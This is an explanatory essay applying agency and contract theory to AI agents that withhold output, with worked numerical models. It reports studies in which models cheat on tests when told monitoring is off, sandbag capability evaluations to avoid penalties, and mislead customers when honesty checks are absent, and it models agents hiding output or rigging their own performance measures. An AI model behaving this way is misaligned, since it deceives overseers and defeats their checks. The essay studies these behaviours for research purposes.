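# Rewarding an AI agent that can withhold what it produces

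## The problem and the basic model

In economics, a principal is a party that wants work done and sets the reward for it, and an agent is the party that does the work and responds to the reward. Agency theory studies what terms the principal should offer when the two want different things and the agent knows or does something the principal cannot see. The theory was first developed for cases such as tenant farmers, managers and insurance customers. Economists and computer scientists now also apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Work may have some downside for an AI agent, and the agent may be able to withhold output by not producing it, hiding it or keeping it. A larger reward for delivered output gives the agent a reason to deliver more, but leaves the principal with less of that output.

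Suppose a firm uses an AI research agent to analyze datasets. The agent could finish ten analyses a day but hands over five. The firm is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The company that sells the system, the provider, is a separate party whose interests may differ from the agent's.

Writers on the subject often merge the agent with its provider. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) models an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and grants that this rests partly on conflating agent and provider. As preliminary evidence, it cites a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to two design changes that let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Both changes save computation, which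 raises the provider's profit. But the provider's staff made those changes, so the episode is better evidence about providers' incentives than about agents'.

There is also an innocent reading of the five missing analyses, which is that the agent tried and failed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that harm from AI agents is often a matter of competence, where harm from human agents often comes from disloyalty. The example stipulates that the agent could have finished ten, so the shortfall is a choice. (Talk of choice need not imply an inner life: Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, allow "AI preferences" to be mere shorthand for coherent behavior.)

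Effort is whatever the agent gives up to produce. For the research agent, that might be compute or progress on another goal. Output is the finished analyses, and delivered output is the part that reaches the firm. Surplus is the value of the output minus the cost of producing it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) compares the surplus to a pie. The contract's terms affect both how large a pie the agent chooses to make and how the two parties divide it.

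Any workable terms have to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting as by refusing. If the research agent could refuse and spend its compute elsewhere, the firm has to match what that alternative is worth to the agent. The incentive constraint requires that, once the agent has accepted, it does best by acting as the firm intends. A flat daily fee can easily meet the participation constraint but fail the incentive constraint, because the agent receives the fee whether it finishes ten analyses or none.

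Limited liability restricts the terms further, because the firm can deny the agent a reward but cannot charge it. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) credits this standard version of the rule to a 1983 model by Sappington. The rule suits an AI agent fairly well, since it usually has no assets to pay a fine with.

Information rent is the surplus an agent keeps because it knows something the principal does not. If the firm cannot tell an agent that can produce ten a day from one that can produce five, the better agent can pose as the worse one and get terms generous enough for the worse one to accept. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) treats some information rent as unavoidable whenever the agent has private information.

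### Effort, productivity and output

The firm may be unable to observe the agent's effort, its productivity, or its output. Economists call unseen effort hidden action. The firm receives five analyses and cannot tell whether the agent worked hard on difficult data or put little effort into easy data. With hidden information, the firm does not know how easily the agent can produce analyses, so it cannot tell whether five is a good day's output. When output itself is hidden, the firm does not even know how many analyses exist.

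*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) centers on hidden action and hidden knowledge. It adds a third case, nonverifiability, in which the principal and agent both know what happened but no court can establish it. Hidden output differs from nonverifiability because the firm does not know what the agent produced.

In the standard model of hidden action, the agent cannot hide its output, because both parties observe the outcome. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) restates the version that Holmström published in 1979. The principal offers a contract with a rule for sharing the outcome, chosen to maximize what the principal expects to have left, subject to the participation and incentive constraints. If the agent accepts, it picks an effort level. Effort and chance together determine the outcome, which the two parties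 share by the rule. Chance is essential to the model because, if the principal knew what luck had contributed, it could work back from the outcome to the effort and pay for effort directly.

An example from Dütting and colleagues shows how the model works and where it fails. The agent has three actions, which cost it 0, 1 and 2, and the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. The free action always yields 0. The action that costs 1 yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 4. The action that costs 2 yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 6. The best contract pays the agent 3 when the outcome is 7 and nothing otherwise. Under this contract, the action that costs 2 earns the agent 2.5 on average, or 0.5 after its cost. The action that costs 1 also leaves it 0.5, but the model assumes the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, so it chooses the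 action that costs 2. The principal keeps 3.5 of the surplus of 4. It gives up the other 0.5 even though it knows every cost and probability, because it cannot see the action and cannot charge the agent an entry fee.

The contract was optimal only because the principal was sure to observe the outcome. Suppose instead that the agent can report a failure, keep a result worth 7 to the principal, and use it to gain some fraction of that value. The contract offers 3 for the result, so the agent does better by hiding it whenever the fraction exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

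Most recent work still assumes that the principal sees the outcome. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), the agent can conceal which actions are open to it, but its outcomes remain perfectly observable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) drops this assumption, and an agent with a bonus at stake then reports success on every task that nobody verifies. The research agent, by contrast, can withhold analyses but cannot claim extra ones, because the firm can count what it receives. Bergemann and colleagues build a similar asymmetry into their theory of capabilities, which an agent can conceal but not fake. For analyses this is an idealization, since a careless analysis can pass for a sound one, and the model below ignores quality.

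### A running model and the forms of withholding

Each unit of output is worth 1 to the principal, and each analysis counts as ten units, so a full day's work is 100 units. Producing y units costs the agent y²/(2k), where k is its productivity. The next unit costs about y/k, which rises as the agent produces more. Assuming a rising cost is reasonable if the agent gives up its least valuable alternatives first, though the exact formula is chosen for convenience.

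Producing another unit is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 1, which holds until y = k. With k = 100, the efficient output is 100 units, the cost is 10,000/200 = 50, and the surplus is 50. If the agent made 120 units, the cost would rise to 72 and the surplus would fall to 48. If it made only 50, the cost would be 12.5 and the surplus 37.5. Half the efficient output yields three quarters of the maximum surplus because later units cost more to produce.

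When 50 units arrive, the agent may never have made the other 50, may have made them and then destroyed them or buried them where they are no use to anyone, or may have kept them for its own use. To compare these cases, let the retention value λ (lambda) be what one undelivered unit is worth to the agent. It ranges from 0, if the unit is useless to the agent, to 1, if the unit is as good as payment.

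The symbol λ comes from finance. DeMarzo and Sannikov (2004), in *A Continuous-Time Agency Model of Optimal Contracting and Capital Structure*, study an entrepreneur who runs a project on investors' money. The investors see his reports and payments but not the actual cash flows, and he keeps a fraction λ of whatever he conceals. In their numerical example, the project earns 10 per period on average, and diverting money wastes 20% of it, so λ is 0.8. He can instead stop working, which gives him a private benefit of 8 and reduces average earnings from 10 to 0. Either way he gains 8 for every 10 the investors lose, and the same contract deters both. It gives him 80% of the firm's equity, so a dollar paid out as dividends brings him as much as a dollar he diverts. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues likewise measure the severity of the problem by the rate at which an entrepreneur can turn concealed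 funds into consumption. The higher the rate, the more strongly his rewards have to depend on results.

For an AI agent, λ presumably depends on the kind of work. An analysis of a retailer's sales figures is probably of little use to the agent whatever its goals, so λ is near 0. Compute, access credentials or working software could serve many goals, so λ might be close to 1. Nobody can determine λ from the task alone, because it also depends on the agent's goals.

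With 50 units delivered and k = 100, the agent's position before any payment is as follows.

| What happens to the other 50 units | Production cost | Value to the agent of what it keeps | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never makes them | 12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| The agent makes them and destroys or buries them | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| The agent makes them and keeps them for its own use | 50 | 50λ | 50λ − 50 |

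The agent saves 37.5 by not making the 50 units it would not deliver. Making and keeping all 50 is therefore better than making none of them only if 50λ exceeds 37.5, which means λ must be above 0.75. The agent can also make just some of them, and it does best by producing until the next unit costs λ. At λ = 0.8 it makes 80 units, delivers 50 and keeps 30. Those 30 are worth 24 to it and cost an extra 19.5 to make, for a gain of 4.5. If λ is 0.5 or less, it makes only the 50 units it delivers.

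As the table suggests, destroying finished work makes no sense within a single day, because an agent that expected to destroy the work would not have done it. Destruction can make sense if the agent learns the terms only after finishing the work, or if a visible record of ten analyses would lead to harsher terms the next day.

The firm receives five analyses in every case, but the remaining surplus depends on what happens to the missing units. Counting the agent's gains as well as the firm's, it is 37.5 if the agent never makes them, zero if it destroys them, and 50λ if it keeps them all, though the firm may care very much what the agent does with the units it keeps.

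### What a fully informed principal could take

Suppose the firm knows that k is 100 and can enforce a quota. It demands 50 units a day and lets the agent keep the rest, which for now is assumed to be worth as much to the agent as payment (λ = 1). Each unit beyond the quota is therefore worth 1 to the agent, so it produces until the next unit costs 1, at 100 units. It delivers 50, keeps 50 and bears a cost of 50, which leaves it as well off as if it had refused. The firm gets 50, the whole surplus. Like a tenant farmer's fixed rent, the quota does not reduce effort, because the amount owed stays the same however much the agent produces.

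This is the full-information benchmark, and it fits Laffont and Martimort's remark that a principal could perfectly control an agent without private information. The agent still makes ten analyses and hands over five, but the firm has agreed to this arrangement and could not do better.

The benchmark assumes that the firm knows k. Suppose the firm cannot tell whether k is 100 or 50, and offers terms that an agent with k = 50 would just accept, which are 25 in payment for 50 units. The weaker agent spends 25 and breaks even. The stronger one produces the same 50 units at a cost of 12.5 and keeps the other 12.5 as information rent. It could finish ten analyses but hands over five, this time because the terms make that profitable. The firm gets 25 from the stronger agent, half of what it would get with full information. Of the 25 it loses, 12.5 goes to the agent as rent and 12.5 is surplus that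 is never produced. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* describes agency rents as economists' measure of what a failure costs the principal, but in this example the rent accounts for only half the cost.

Counting deliveries is also not enough to enforce a quota. Suppose the firm knows k but sees only what the agent delivers, and limited liability rules out a fine. The agent can accept the terms, deliver nothing and keep whatever it makes. Its best plan is then to make 100λ units, for a gain of 50λ². To obtain all 100 units, the firm must cover the production cost of 50 and pay another 50λ² so that the agent does at least as well by delivering. This leaves the firm with 50(1 − λ²), which is 37.5 at λ = 0.5, 18 at λ = 0.8 and 0 at λ = 1.

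The firm must also know what the agent values. If each retained unit is worth only 0.5 to the agent, it will refuse a quota of 50 that lets it keep the rest, because the best it could do under that quota is make exactly 50 units and lose 12.5. The firm can still reach the benchmark by collecting all 100 units and giving the agent some other reward that it values at 50, provided such a reward exists and the firm knows what it is. The firm must also give something up to provide the reward, or there is no trade-off to study. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising an AI agent's reward need not cost money, as when a developer increases a number in training. The running model concerns rewards that the firm does have to give up, such as compute or a portion of the results.

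Laffont and Martimort also assume that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court enforces the contract. If the research agent could get 20 by refusing, the highest quota it would accept would fall from 50 to 30, and an agent able to bargain might push it lower. Without a court or some substitute, the firm could promise the agent half its output and then take everything once the work was finished. An agent that expected this would not make the other 50 units.

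## Finding out what the agent values and whether it responds to reward

The quotas and payments in the running model assume that the firm knows what the research agent gives up by working and what would compensate it. Both are fairly clear for a tenant farmer, who finds the work tiring and wants money or grain, but neither is clear for an AI system, which may not respond to any reward. So before choosing a share or a payment, the designer has to decide what effort, cost and reward mean for the agent, and then test whether it responds.

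### What effort and reward could mean

The agent might be the provider. Effort is then the compute the provider spends on the firm's analyses, cost is what the provider pays for that compute, and reward is the price the firm pays. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's model works this way. This reading is convenient because compute can be measured in dollars and companies clearly respond to money. But the firm then has to make its offer to the provider. If the provider has capped how long the AI model can think about each dataset, promising the AI model a bonus will not lift the cap.

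The agent might instead be the model itself, and doing the work might mean less progress on its own goals. A reward is then anything that advances those goals, such as compute for the model's own use, more autonomy, or a donation to a cause. But nobody knows what the goals are. Transformer's news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports anecdotal evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, draws fractals when it has tokens (the units of text by which providers meter usage) to use as it likes. Even if Claude likes fractals, it might not finish more analyses to get more of them. It is also unclear who would receive the reward. A reward that benefits the instance in one conversation may mean nothing to the instance in the next, even though the same model runs both.

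Or "agent" might be just shorthand for coherent behavior, as Bergemann and colleagues allow. Cost is then something an analyst infers from the system's choices, provided they are stable and consistent. Suppose undelivered output is useless to the research agent, and it delivers 50 units when the firm pays 0.5 per unit and 60 when the firm pays 0.6. In the running model, the next unit costs y/k and the agent stops when that cost reaches the payment, so both observations give k = 100.

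Strictly speaking, the firm has learned k multiplied by how much the agent values the payment. Two agents would make the same choices if one needed twice as much effort to produce the same output but also valued the payment twice as much. The difference doesn't matter for setting this payment, but it would matter if the firm switched to another reward, which the agent might value more or less.

The readings suggest different remedies for the five missing analyses. If the provider is saving compute, the firm should buy a better service. If the model would rather be doing something else, the firm could offer it some of that. A firm that takes the behavioral reading can try both remedies and see which one increases output.

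### Free rewards and costly rewards

Raising a training score costs the developer nothing, unlike the rewards in the running model, which the firm bears a cost to provide. The table compares the two kinds of reward for an agent with k = 100 that has no use for undelivered output. How the agent values a training score is an assumption of the table.

| Reward for each delivered unit | Output | Production cost | What the firm has left |
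|---|---|---|---|
| Score worth 0.5 to the agent | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Score worth 1 to the agent | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Half a unit of output | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| One unit of output | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Doubling the agent's reward doubles output whether the reward is a score or some of the output itself. The firm keeps all of the output if it doubles the score, but none if it doubles the agent's share. Getting effort therefore conflicts with keeping the results only when the reward transfers something from the firm to the agent.

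In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the agent receives its own payoff plus the designer's reward, so a large enough reward outweighs anything else the agent wants. In one of their examples with several agents, rewards are free and unlimited, and the designer can bring about any outcome, provided the agents hold different beliefs about one another. They offer this as a benchmark, but in practice free rewards have several limits, so the designer cannot rely on them alone.

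A score can only reward what the developer measures. Suppose the developer can tell whether the research agent has delivered at least 50 units, but not how many more. Any score worth 12.5 or more to the agent makes producing 50 units worthwhile, but even a score a hundred times larger won't make it produce more. To get 100 units, the developer needs a measurement that distinguishes 100 units from 50.

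Bad measurements can also reward the wrong work. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks in which one of the four tests had a wrong expected answer. A program that followed the written specification failed that test, and passing all four required hard-coding the wrong answer. The prompt gave DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, a hidden goal of maximizing its test score. The model cheated in 16 of 100 attempts after a notice that the monitor for such cheating was down, and never cheated when the monitor was running.

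A training score is also limited as a reward because it changes the agent. A farmer who gets a higher rent rebate keeps the same tastes, but training adjusts a model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely, and it may change other behavior too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write code with security holes. The model also began recommending an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse. They compare a training objective to an incomplete contract because the developer cannot write down everything that matters, so the model may optimize something else. A larger score does not fix this and may entrench whatever the model has mistakenly learned.

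Free rewards can also lead to too much output. A score worth 2 per unit would lead the research agent to produce 200 units at a production cost of 200, which wipes out the surplus. The developer pays for this waste if the cost is compute on its own bill.

A firm that rents the research agent usually has no access to its training. It can offer money, compute or permissions, but each has a downside for the firm. Giving the agent more autonomy mostly adds risk. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Jipu Su assumes that expected damage from an agent's actions rises with the square of its authority, so doubling the authority quadruples the expected damage. Compute is a reward only if the agent can use it for something the agent values. If the agent can use it only on the firm's datasets, the extra compute just equips it better for the firm's work.

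### The objection that AI systems lack self-interest

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that incentive schemes suit AI systems, because such schemes rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. He quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever their programming tells them to. Developers would therefore have to build in some self-interest before schemes like equity compensation could work. Kolt thinks this could backfire by creating the problem that agency law tries to solve. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

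Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, but developers could in principle design an AI agent's reward function so that the agent has no wish to shirk. Monitoring and incentive contracts would then be unnecessary. They also warn that nobody can be sure what a trained model is optimizing, so it would be rash to assume that the design has succeeded.

I think Oliver's warning is a good reason not to make an AI agent want money just so that a firm can pay it. But the wider objection proves less than it seems to.

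Even an unselfish agent has a reason to withhold output if delivering everything would set back its goal. In one experiment described below, the model's stated goal was to help as many users as possible, and it deliberately gave wrong answers because a high score would have taken it away from those users. The objection also doesn't apply when the provider is the agent, since providers are as self-interested as any other company.

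A 2020 debate about AI risk raised a similar question about how far agency theory applies to AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humans' expense. Robin Hanson, an economist, read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. He said the burden of argument falls on anyone who thinks AI will differ radically from the cases in the agency literature. Christiano answered that the rents could be of ordinary size, and that he worried about what AI systems would do with them after accumulating them. Stuart Armstrong objected that the theory assumes enforceable contracts, which very capable AI systems might be able to ignore. A possible reply is that people will mostly delegate by shaping an AI system's motives, with no contract to enforce, but then the limits of free rewards apply again.

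Hanson's and Christiano's arguments both depend on an AI system being able to keep and use what it earns, which is doubtful for many current systems. A research agent that loses its memory and compute allowance every evening has little use for a bonus next week, unless it cares about something outside itself that the bonus could pay for.

Under a revealed-preference approach, the designer does not need to settle whether an AI system really wants anything. Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how the bidders' brains work. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a similar point about deals, telling the publication Transformer that AI systems only have to act as though they can make them.

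This reply works only if the behavior is steady enough to base a contract on, and the evidence is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite one 2025 study in which language models' choices were consistent with maximizing expected utility, and another from the same year that challenges the idea that the models have stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues add that in most settings a model's preferences depend on its instructions. A model instructed to make a million dollars may value compute that it would ignore when summarizing a report.

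### Experiments with promises, payments and penalties

The simplest experiment is to promise a model a bonus and see whether it does better work. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su gave a small DeepSeek model 60 short office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and planning projects. One version of the prompt was neutral, and the other told the model that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The model completed 54 tasks with the neutral prompt and 52 with the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

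Su's experiment could hardly have found an effect of framing, though Su concludes that there is none. Nearly all the failures were among the 15 scheduling tasks, so the model had almost no room to improve on the other 45. Su also acknowledges that the promised bonus did not exist. The model may have had nothing to gain, may not have believed the promise, or may already have been doing its best. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model has a preference. At most it suggests that this model has no strong trained habit of working harder when a prompt mentions a bonus.

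The other half of the experiment used the same two prompts but sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger thinking budget, and allowed a second attempt after any failure. All 60 tasks then succeeded with either prompt, and success on the scheduling tasks rose from 60% to 100% with the neutral prompt. (The abstract gives p = 0.008 for this rise, but the results section gives that value for success across all tasks with the bonus prompt.) Su counts this as evidence for allocating resources through a contract. Such allocation may well be a good way to get the work done, but the result isn't evidence about motivation, because a different model did the work and could retry after a failure.

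Su also reports how strongly a simulated agent responds to various terms. Raising its bonus rate from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the value delivered per unit of resources by only 1.7%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Cutting its authority from about 3.6 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 4, reduced that value by 74.6%. These results follow from the equations Su wrote for the agent, so they are not evidence of how a real model would respond. Authority has a large effect partly because the simulated agent cannot complete tasks that need more authority than it has.

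According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tested whether letting Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do would stop it from lying to them. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering it a chance to take the objection to Fish.

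Without the comparison with a hearing, the 75% would have looked like a response to payment. Claude apparently responded to the chance to object, which may reflect a real preference about the tasks or a trained habit of voicing objections when invited. The trial can't distinguish between the two, but it gives no sign that Claude valued the money.

Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, told 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that any model reporting its own misalignment would get part of a $100 pool, with more for better evidence. Each model answered five times. Only 6 of the 70 answers reported misalignment: all five from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reported faults were minor, such as making things up or producing biased text when prompted to. The researchers split the pool equally among the six reports and spent it as the models asked, on a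 donation to alignment research and on a test of Gemini 2.0 Flash for bias.

During testing, Finlinson and West added a line saying that they would not actually pay, and the models behaved similarly with and without it. This suggests that the models did not confess for the money, though the researchers mention the similarity only in passing and give no figures. Finlinson and West suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on a narrower definition of misalignment than Google does. If so, the results mostly reflect how the models were trained to use the word "misalignment". The spending requests also reveal little about what the models want, because the prompt suggested donations and computing credits.

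A bounty can also reward the wrong behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that the reward gave it a reason to make its faults sound important, and offered this as an example of its own misalignment. Transformer raises the worse possibility that a model might scheme to sell the evidence afterwards.

The largest effect comes from an experiment with a penalty. Haroen and colleagues studied sandbagging (strategic underperformance) in the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, some with a note saying that they were part of a test for dangerous capabilities and that a model scoring above the limit would lose capabilities. The model deliberately gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions with the note. After the researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents that described the test and its penalty as real, the figure rose to 96%. The model never underperformed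 without the note, before or after the fine-tuning.

The model underperformed more after the fine-tuning mainly because it took the penalty in the note seriously more often. Haroen and colleagues sorted its answers by whether its written reasoning accepted the note or suspected a trick. Before the fine-tuning, the model accepted the note on about 42% of questions and deliberately failed nearly all of those (40% of all questions). Afterwards it accepted the note on about 96% and again deliberately failed nearly all of those (95% of all questions). So when an offer has no effect, the agent may still value the reward but doubt that it will arrive.

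But the experiment does not show that Kimi K2.6 has its own preference against scoring well. The system prompt gave the model its goal, explained that a high score would end its chance to pursue that goal, and told it to underperform covertly on such tests. The model was playing a role as instructed, and it had been taught a belief about when the role applied. Haroen and colleagues used such prompts because none of the 13 open-weight models they surveyed reliably hid a goal from its overseers without being prompted to.

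Another experiment by Haroen and colleagues comes closer to measuring a disposition in the model itself. They used a version of GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. They had it act as a sales assistant and told it in the prompt that its reward was 1 if the customer signed up and 0 if not, but did not tell it to pursue the reward. When a notice said that nobody would check its honesty, the model misled customers by leaving out important terms in 9% of conversations, and in 33% after fine-tuning that made the notice more believable. With the honesty check running, it did so in less than 1%. The original GPT OSS 120B, given the same fine-tuning, stayed below 1% in both cases.

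Training can therefore make a model respond to a number that is of no use to it. For a designer, whether this response is reliable matters more than whether to call it a preference or a trained habit. The response was fragile. Under the team's first fine-tuning recipe, the gap between the checked and unchecked conditions varied between about zero and over 70 percentage points at different stages of training.

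None of these experiments measured how much more work an AI model delivers as a costly reward grows, which is the quantity the running model needs.

### Checks a designer can run

The firm can measure directly whether the agent responds to reward by varying the reward. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su proposes changing one term at a time by about 25% on a random selection of tasks matched for difficulty and value, while holding everything else fixed. The tasks need to leave room for improvement. The firm needs about 350 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Su's experiment had 15 scheduling tasks in each group.

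The firm should look at the agent's output, not its own profit. In the running model, raising the agent's share from 0.5 to 0.6 increases output from 50 to 60 but cuts the firm's profit from 25 to 24. A firm that watched only its profit might conclude that the agent had ignored the raise.

There is also a consistency test that works whatever the agent's costs are. Suppose it delivers y₁ units when the reward is r₁ per unit and y₂ units when the reward is r₂, and let c(y) be its cost of delivering y, including the value of anything it could have kept. If it did the best it could both times, then

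r₁y₁ − c(y₁) ≥ r₁y₂ − c(y₂)

r₂y₂ − c(y₂) ≥ r₂y₁ − c(y₁)

Adding these cancels the costs and leaves (r₂ − r₁)(y₂ − y₁) ≥ 0, so the agent should never deliver less when the reward per unit is higher. Bergemann and colleagues use a much more general condition of this kind to work out what behavior a designer can obtain. If output falls as the rate rises, the running model is wrong about this agent. The agent may, for example, want only a fixed amount of the reward. An agent that wants exactly 20 units of compute will deliver 40 units of output at a rate of 0.5 and only 20 at a rate of 1.

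Next, the firm can keep the reward the same and change only its description. If "bonus", "allowance" and "budget" produce different amounts of work for the same compute, the agent is responding at least partly to the words. The reverse test, changing the reward while keeping the words the same, takes longer because the agent can learn of the change only from experience. It also requires a reward the agent can use. An easy way to check this first is to give the agent some compute with no conditions and see whether it uses it. If it doesn't, offering more compute for extra analyses probably won't help.

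The firm should also check whether the agent believes the offer. Giving it a few small rewards promptly before the test would help. Asking the agent is less reliable, since its answer may be another trained habit.

The firm should then repeat the tests in other settings, because small details can greatly change the results. In one set of agentic tasks, Haroen and colleagues placed a notice that monitoring was off either in a comment inside a script or in a banner that appeared when the script ran. Fine-tuning the model to believe the notice raised cheating by 24 and 45 percentage points in the two banner versions but had no significant effect in the comment versions, so a firm that tested only the comment would have missed the response. The model's reasoning suggested that it suspected developers of planting the comment.

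If output follows the reward through all these changes, the firm can apply the running model to the agent, whatever the agent is like inside. If output follows only the wording, a better prompt will raise output more than a larger payment. If output doesn't change in any of the tests, the agent may lack the ability to do more, or the provider may be limiting its compute. The agent may also have worked out what the tests are for. An agent that expects the results to set its future share has a reason to ignore small rewards while the firm is watching.

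## Choosing the share the agent keeps

Suppose the tests show that the research agent works harder for a larger reward, and the firm has to take that reward from the agent's output. The simplest arrangement is to promise the agent a share s of everything it delivers. Assume for now that undelivered output is useless to the agent (λ = 0), so it delivers everything it makes.

The agent produces until the cost of the next unit reaches s, so its output is y = sk. The agent receives s²k of this, spends half of that on production, and nets s²k/2. The firm keeps the remaining (1 − s)sk. With k = 100, the results are as follows.

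| Share s | Output | Firm keeps | Agent's net gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 21 | 24.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Raising the agent's share from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the surplus by 10.5, because the 30 extra units are worth 30 and cost 19.5 to make. The firm is 9 worse off, though. It gains 6 by keeping a fifth of each new unit, but it pays 15 more for the 50 units it was already getting, an extra 0.3 on each.

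Raising the agent's share s by a small amount Δ brings in kΔ new units, and the firm keeps 1 − s of each. The firm also gives up Δ of each of the sk existing units. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − s = s, so the firm does best when the agent keeps a share of 0.5. Productivity cancels out, so the firm can choose this share without knowing k.

The figure of one half depends on the cost formula. If a 1% larger share raises output by ε%, the best share is ε/(1 + ε). In the running model ε is 1, which gives one half. If output rose with the square of the share, ε would be 2 and the best share would be two thirds. If it rose with the square root, the best share would be one third. So when the firm varies the reward to see whether the agent responds, it should also measure how much output changes.

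The agent's alternatives can also raise the share the firm must offer. If the agent could get 20 by refusing, it will accept only if its net gain of 50s² is at least 20, so the firm must offer about 0.63, which leaves the firm with about 23.

A firm that knows k can do better than it would with any flat share, because most of its loss comes from paying the same rate on every unit. If it paid 0.5 for each of the first 50 units and 0.8 for each one after that, the agent would still make 80 units and the firm would keep 31. It could reach the full-information benchmark of 50 by paying 50 for exactly 100 units. A flat share is still worth using because the firm rarely knows enough to set such a target.

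### The smallest share that gets anything delivered

Now suppose λ is above zero. For each unit it has made, the agent compares the share s with λ. It delivers everything if s is at least λ (assuming it breaks ties in the firm's favor) and withholds everything otherwise.

With λ = 0.7, an offer of 0.5 leaves the firm with nothing, because the agent makes 70 units and keeps them all. The firm has to offer 0.7, and it then receives 70 units and keeps 21. It would prefer to offer 0.5 and keep 25, but the agent would withhold its output at that share. The best share is therefore the larger of 0.5 and λ. As λ rises above 0.5, the firm's part shrinks, to 16 units at λ = 0.8 and 9 at λ = 0.9.

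A firm that is unsure of λ should usually offer the higher share. Suppose λ is either 0.5 or 0.7. An offer of 0.7 earns the firm 21 units a day either way, while an offer of 0.5 earns it 25 if λ is 0.5 and nothing if λ is 0.7. The lower offer is better on average only if the firm is more than 84% sure that λ is 0.5. Inspection that lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.5 would be worth up to 4 units a day to the firm.

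The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every kept unit is equally useful to the agent. If the agent has a use for only a few units, the firm's best arrangement can include letting it keep them. Suppose the agent can use only five units, each worth 0.7 to it. The firm can then offer about 0.53 per delivered unit and let the agent withhold five. The agent makes about 52.5 units and delivers 47.5, and the firm keeps about 22.6, compared with 21 if it paid 0.7 to have everything delivered. If the agent can use 20 units, the firm keeps at most 16 when it allows the withholding, so it should pay 0.7 instead.

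### Letting the agent design the measure

An agent can also gain by controlling how the firm measures its work, even if it never hides or keeps any of its output. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) adds one step to the standard model of hidden effort. Before the principal offers a contract, the agent chooses the measure on which its pay will depend.

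In the simplest example, a task is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. High effort costs the agent c and always succeeds. Low effort costs nothing and succeeds with probability p. If p = 0.4 and c = 0.3, high effort is efficient because it yields a surplus of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for low effort.

Suppose first that the firm sees whether the task succeeded and pays w for success. High effort gives the agent w − 0.3, and low effort gives it 0.4w. High effort is the better choice for the agent if w is at least 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the firm pays 0.5 and keeps 0.5, and the agent nets 0.2.

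Now suppose the agent designs a pass/fail test and the firm can pay only for a pass. The agent picks a test that passes every success and one failure in six, so low effort passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5. High effort is worthwhile for the agent only if w − 0.3 is at least 0.5w, so w must be at least 0.6. The firm pays 0.6 and keeps 0.4, and the agent nets 0.3.

The test never passes a failure, because the agent chooses high effort and high effort never fails. The possibility of a false pass matters only because it makes low effort more attractive to the agent, and the firm has to offer enough to make high effort the better choice. Telling the firm about the flaw does not help, because in the model the firm already knows the test's error rates before it makes its offer.

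The agent passes one failure in six because the firm would rather pay nothing if the test passed any more. A firm that pays nothing still gets 0.4 on average from low effort, and the agent's test leaves it with exactly that. If the test passed one failure in three, low effort would pass with probability 0.6 and the firm would have to pay 0.75. The firm would keep only 0.25, so it would pay nothing and the agent would earn nothing. For other values of p and c, the agent's best ratio of false passes to true passes is 1 − c/(1 − p)², if c is at most (1 − p)².

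Mahzoon and colleagues prove that the agent can always do as well as possible with a measure that has only two results, and suggest this is one reason real performance contracts are often coarse. They also find conditions under which the agent works efficiently and captures all the surplus its effort creates. In the example, total surplus is 0.7 under either test, so the agent's control of the measure only shifts value from the firm to the agent.

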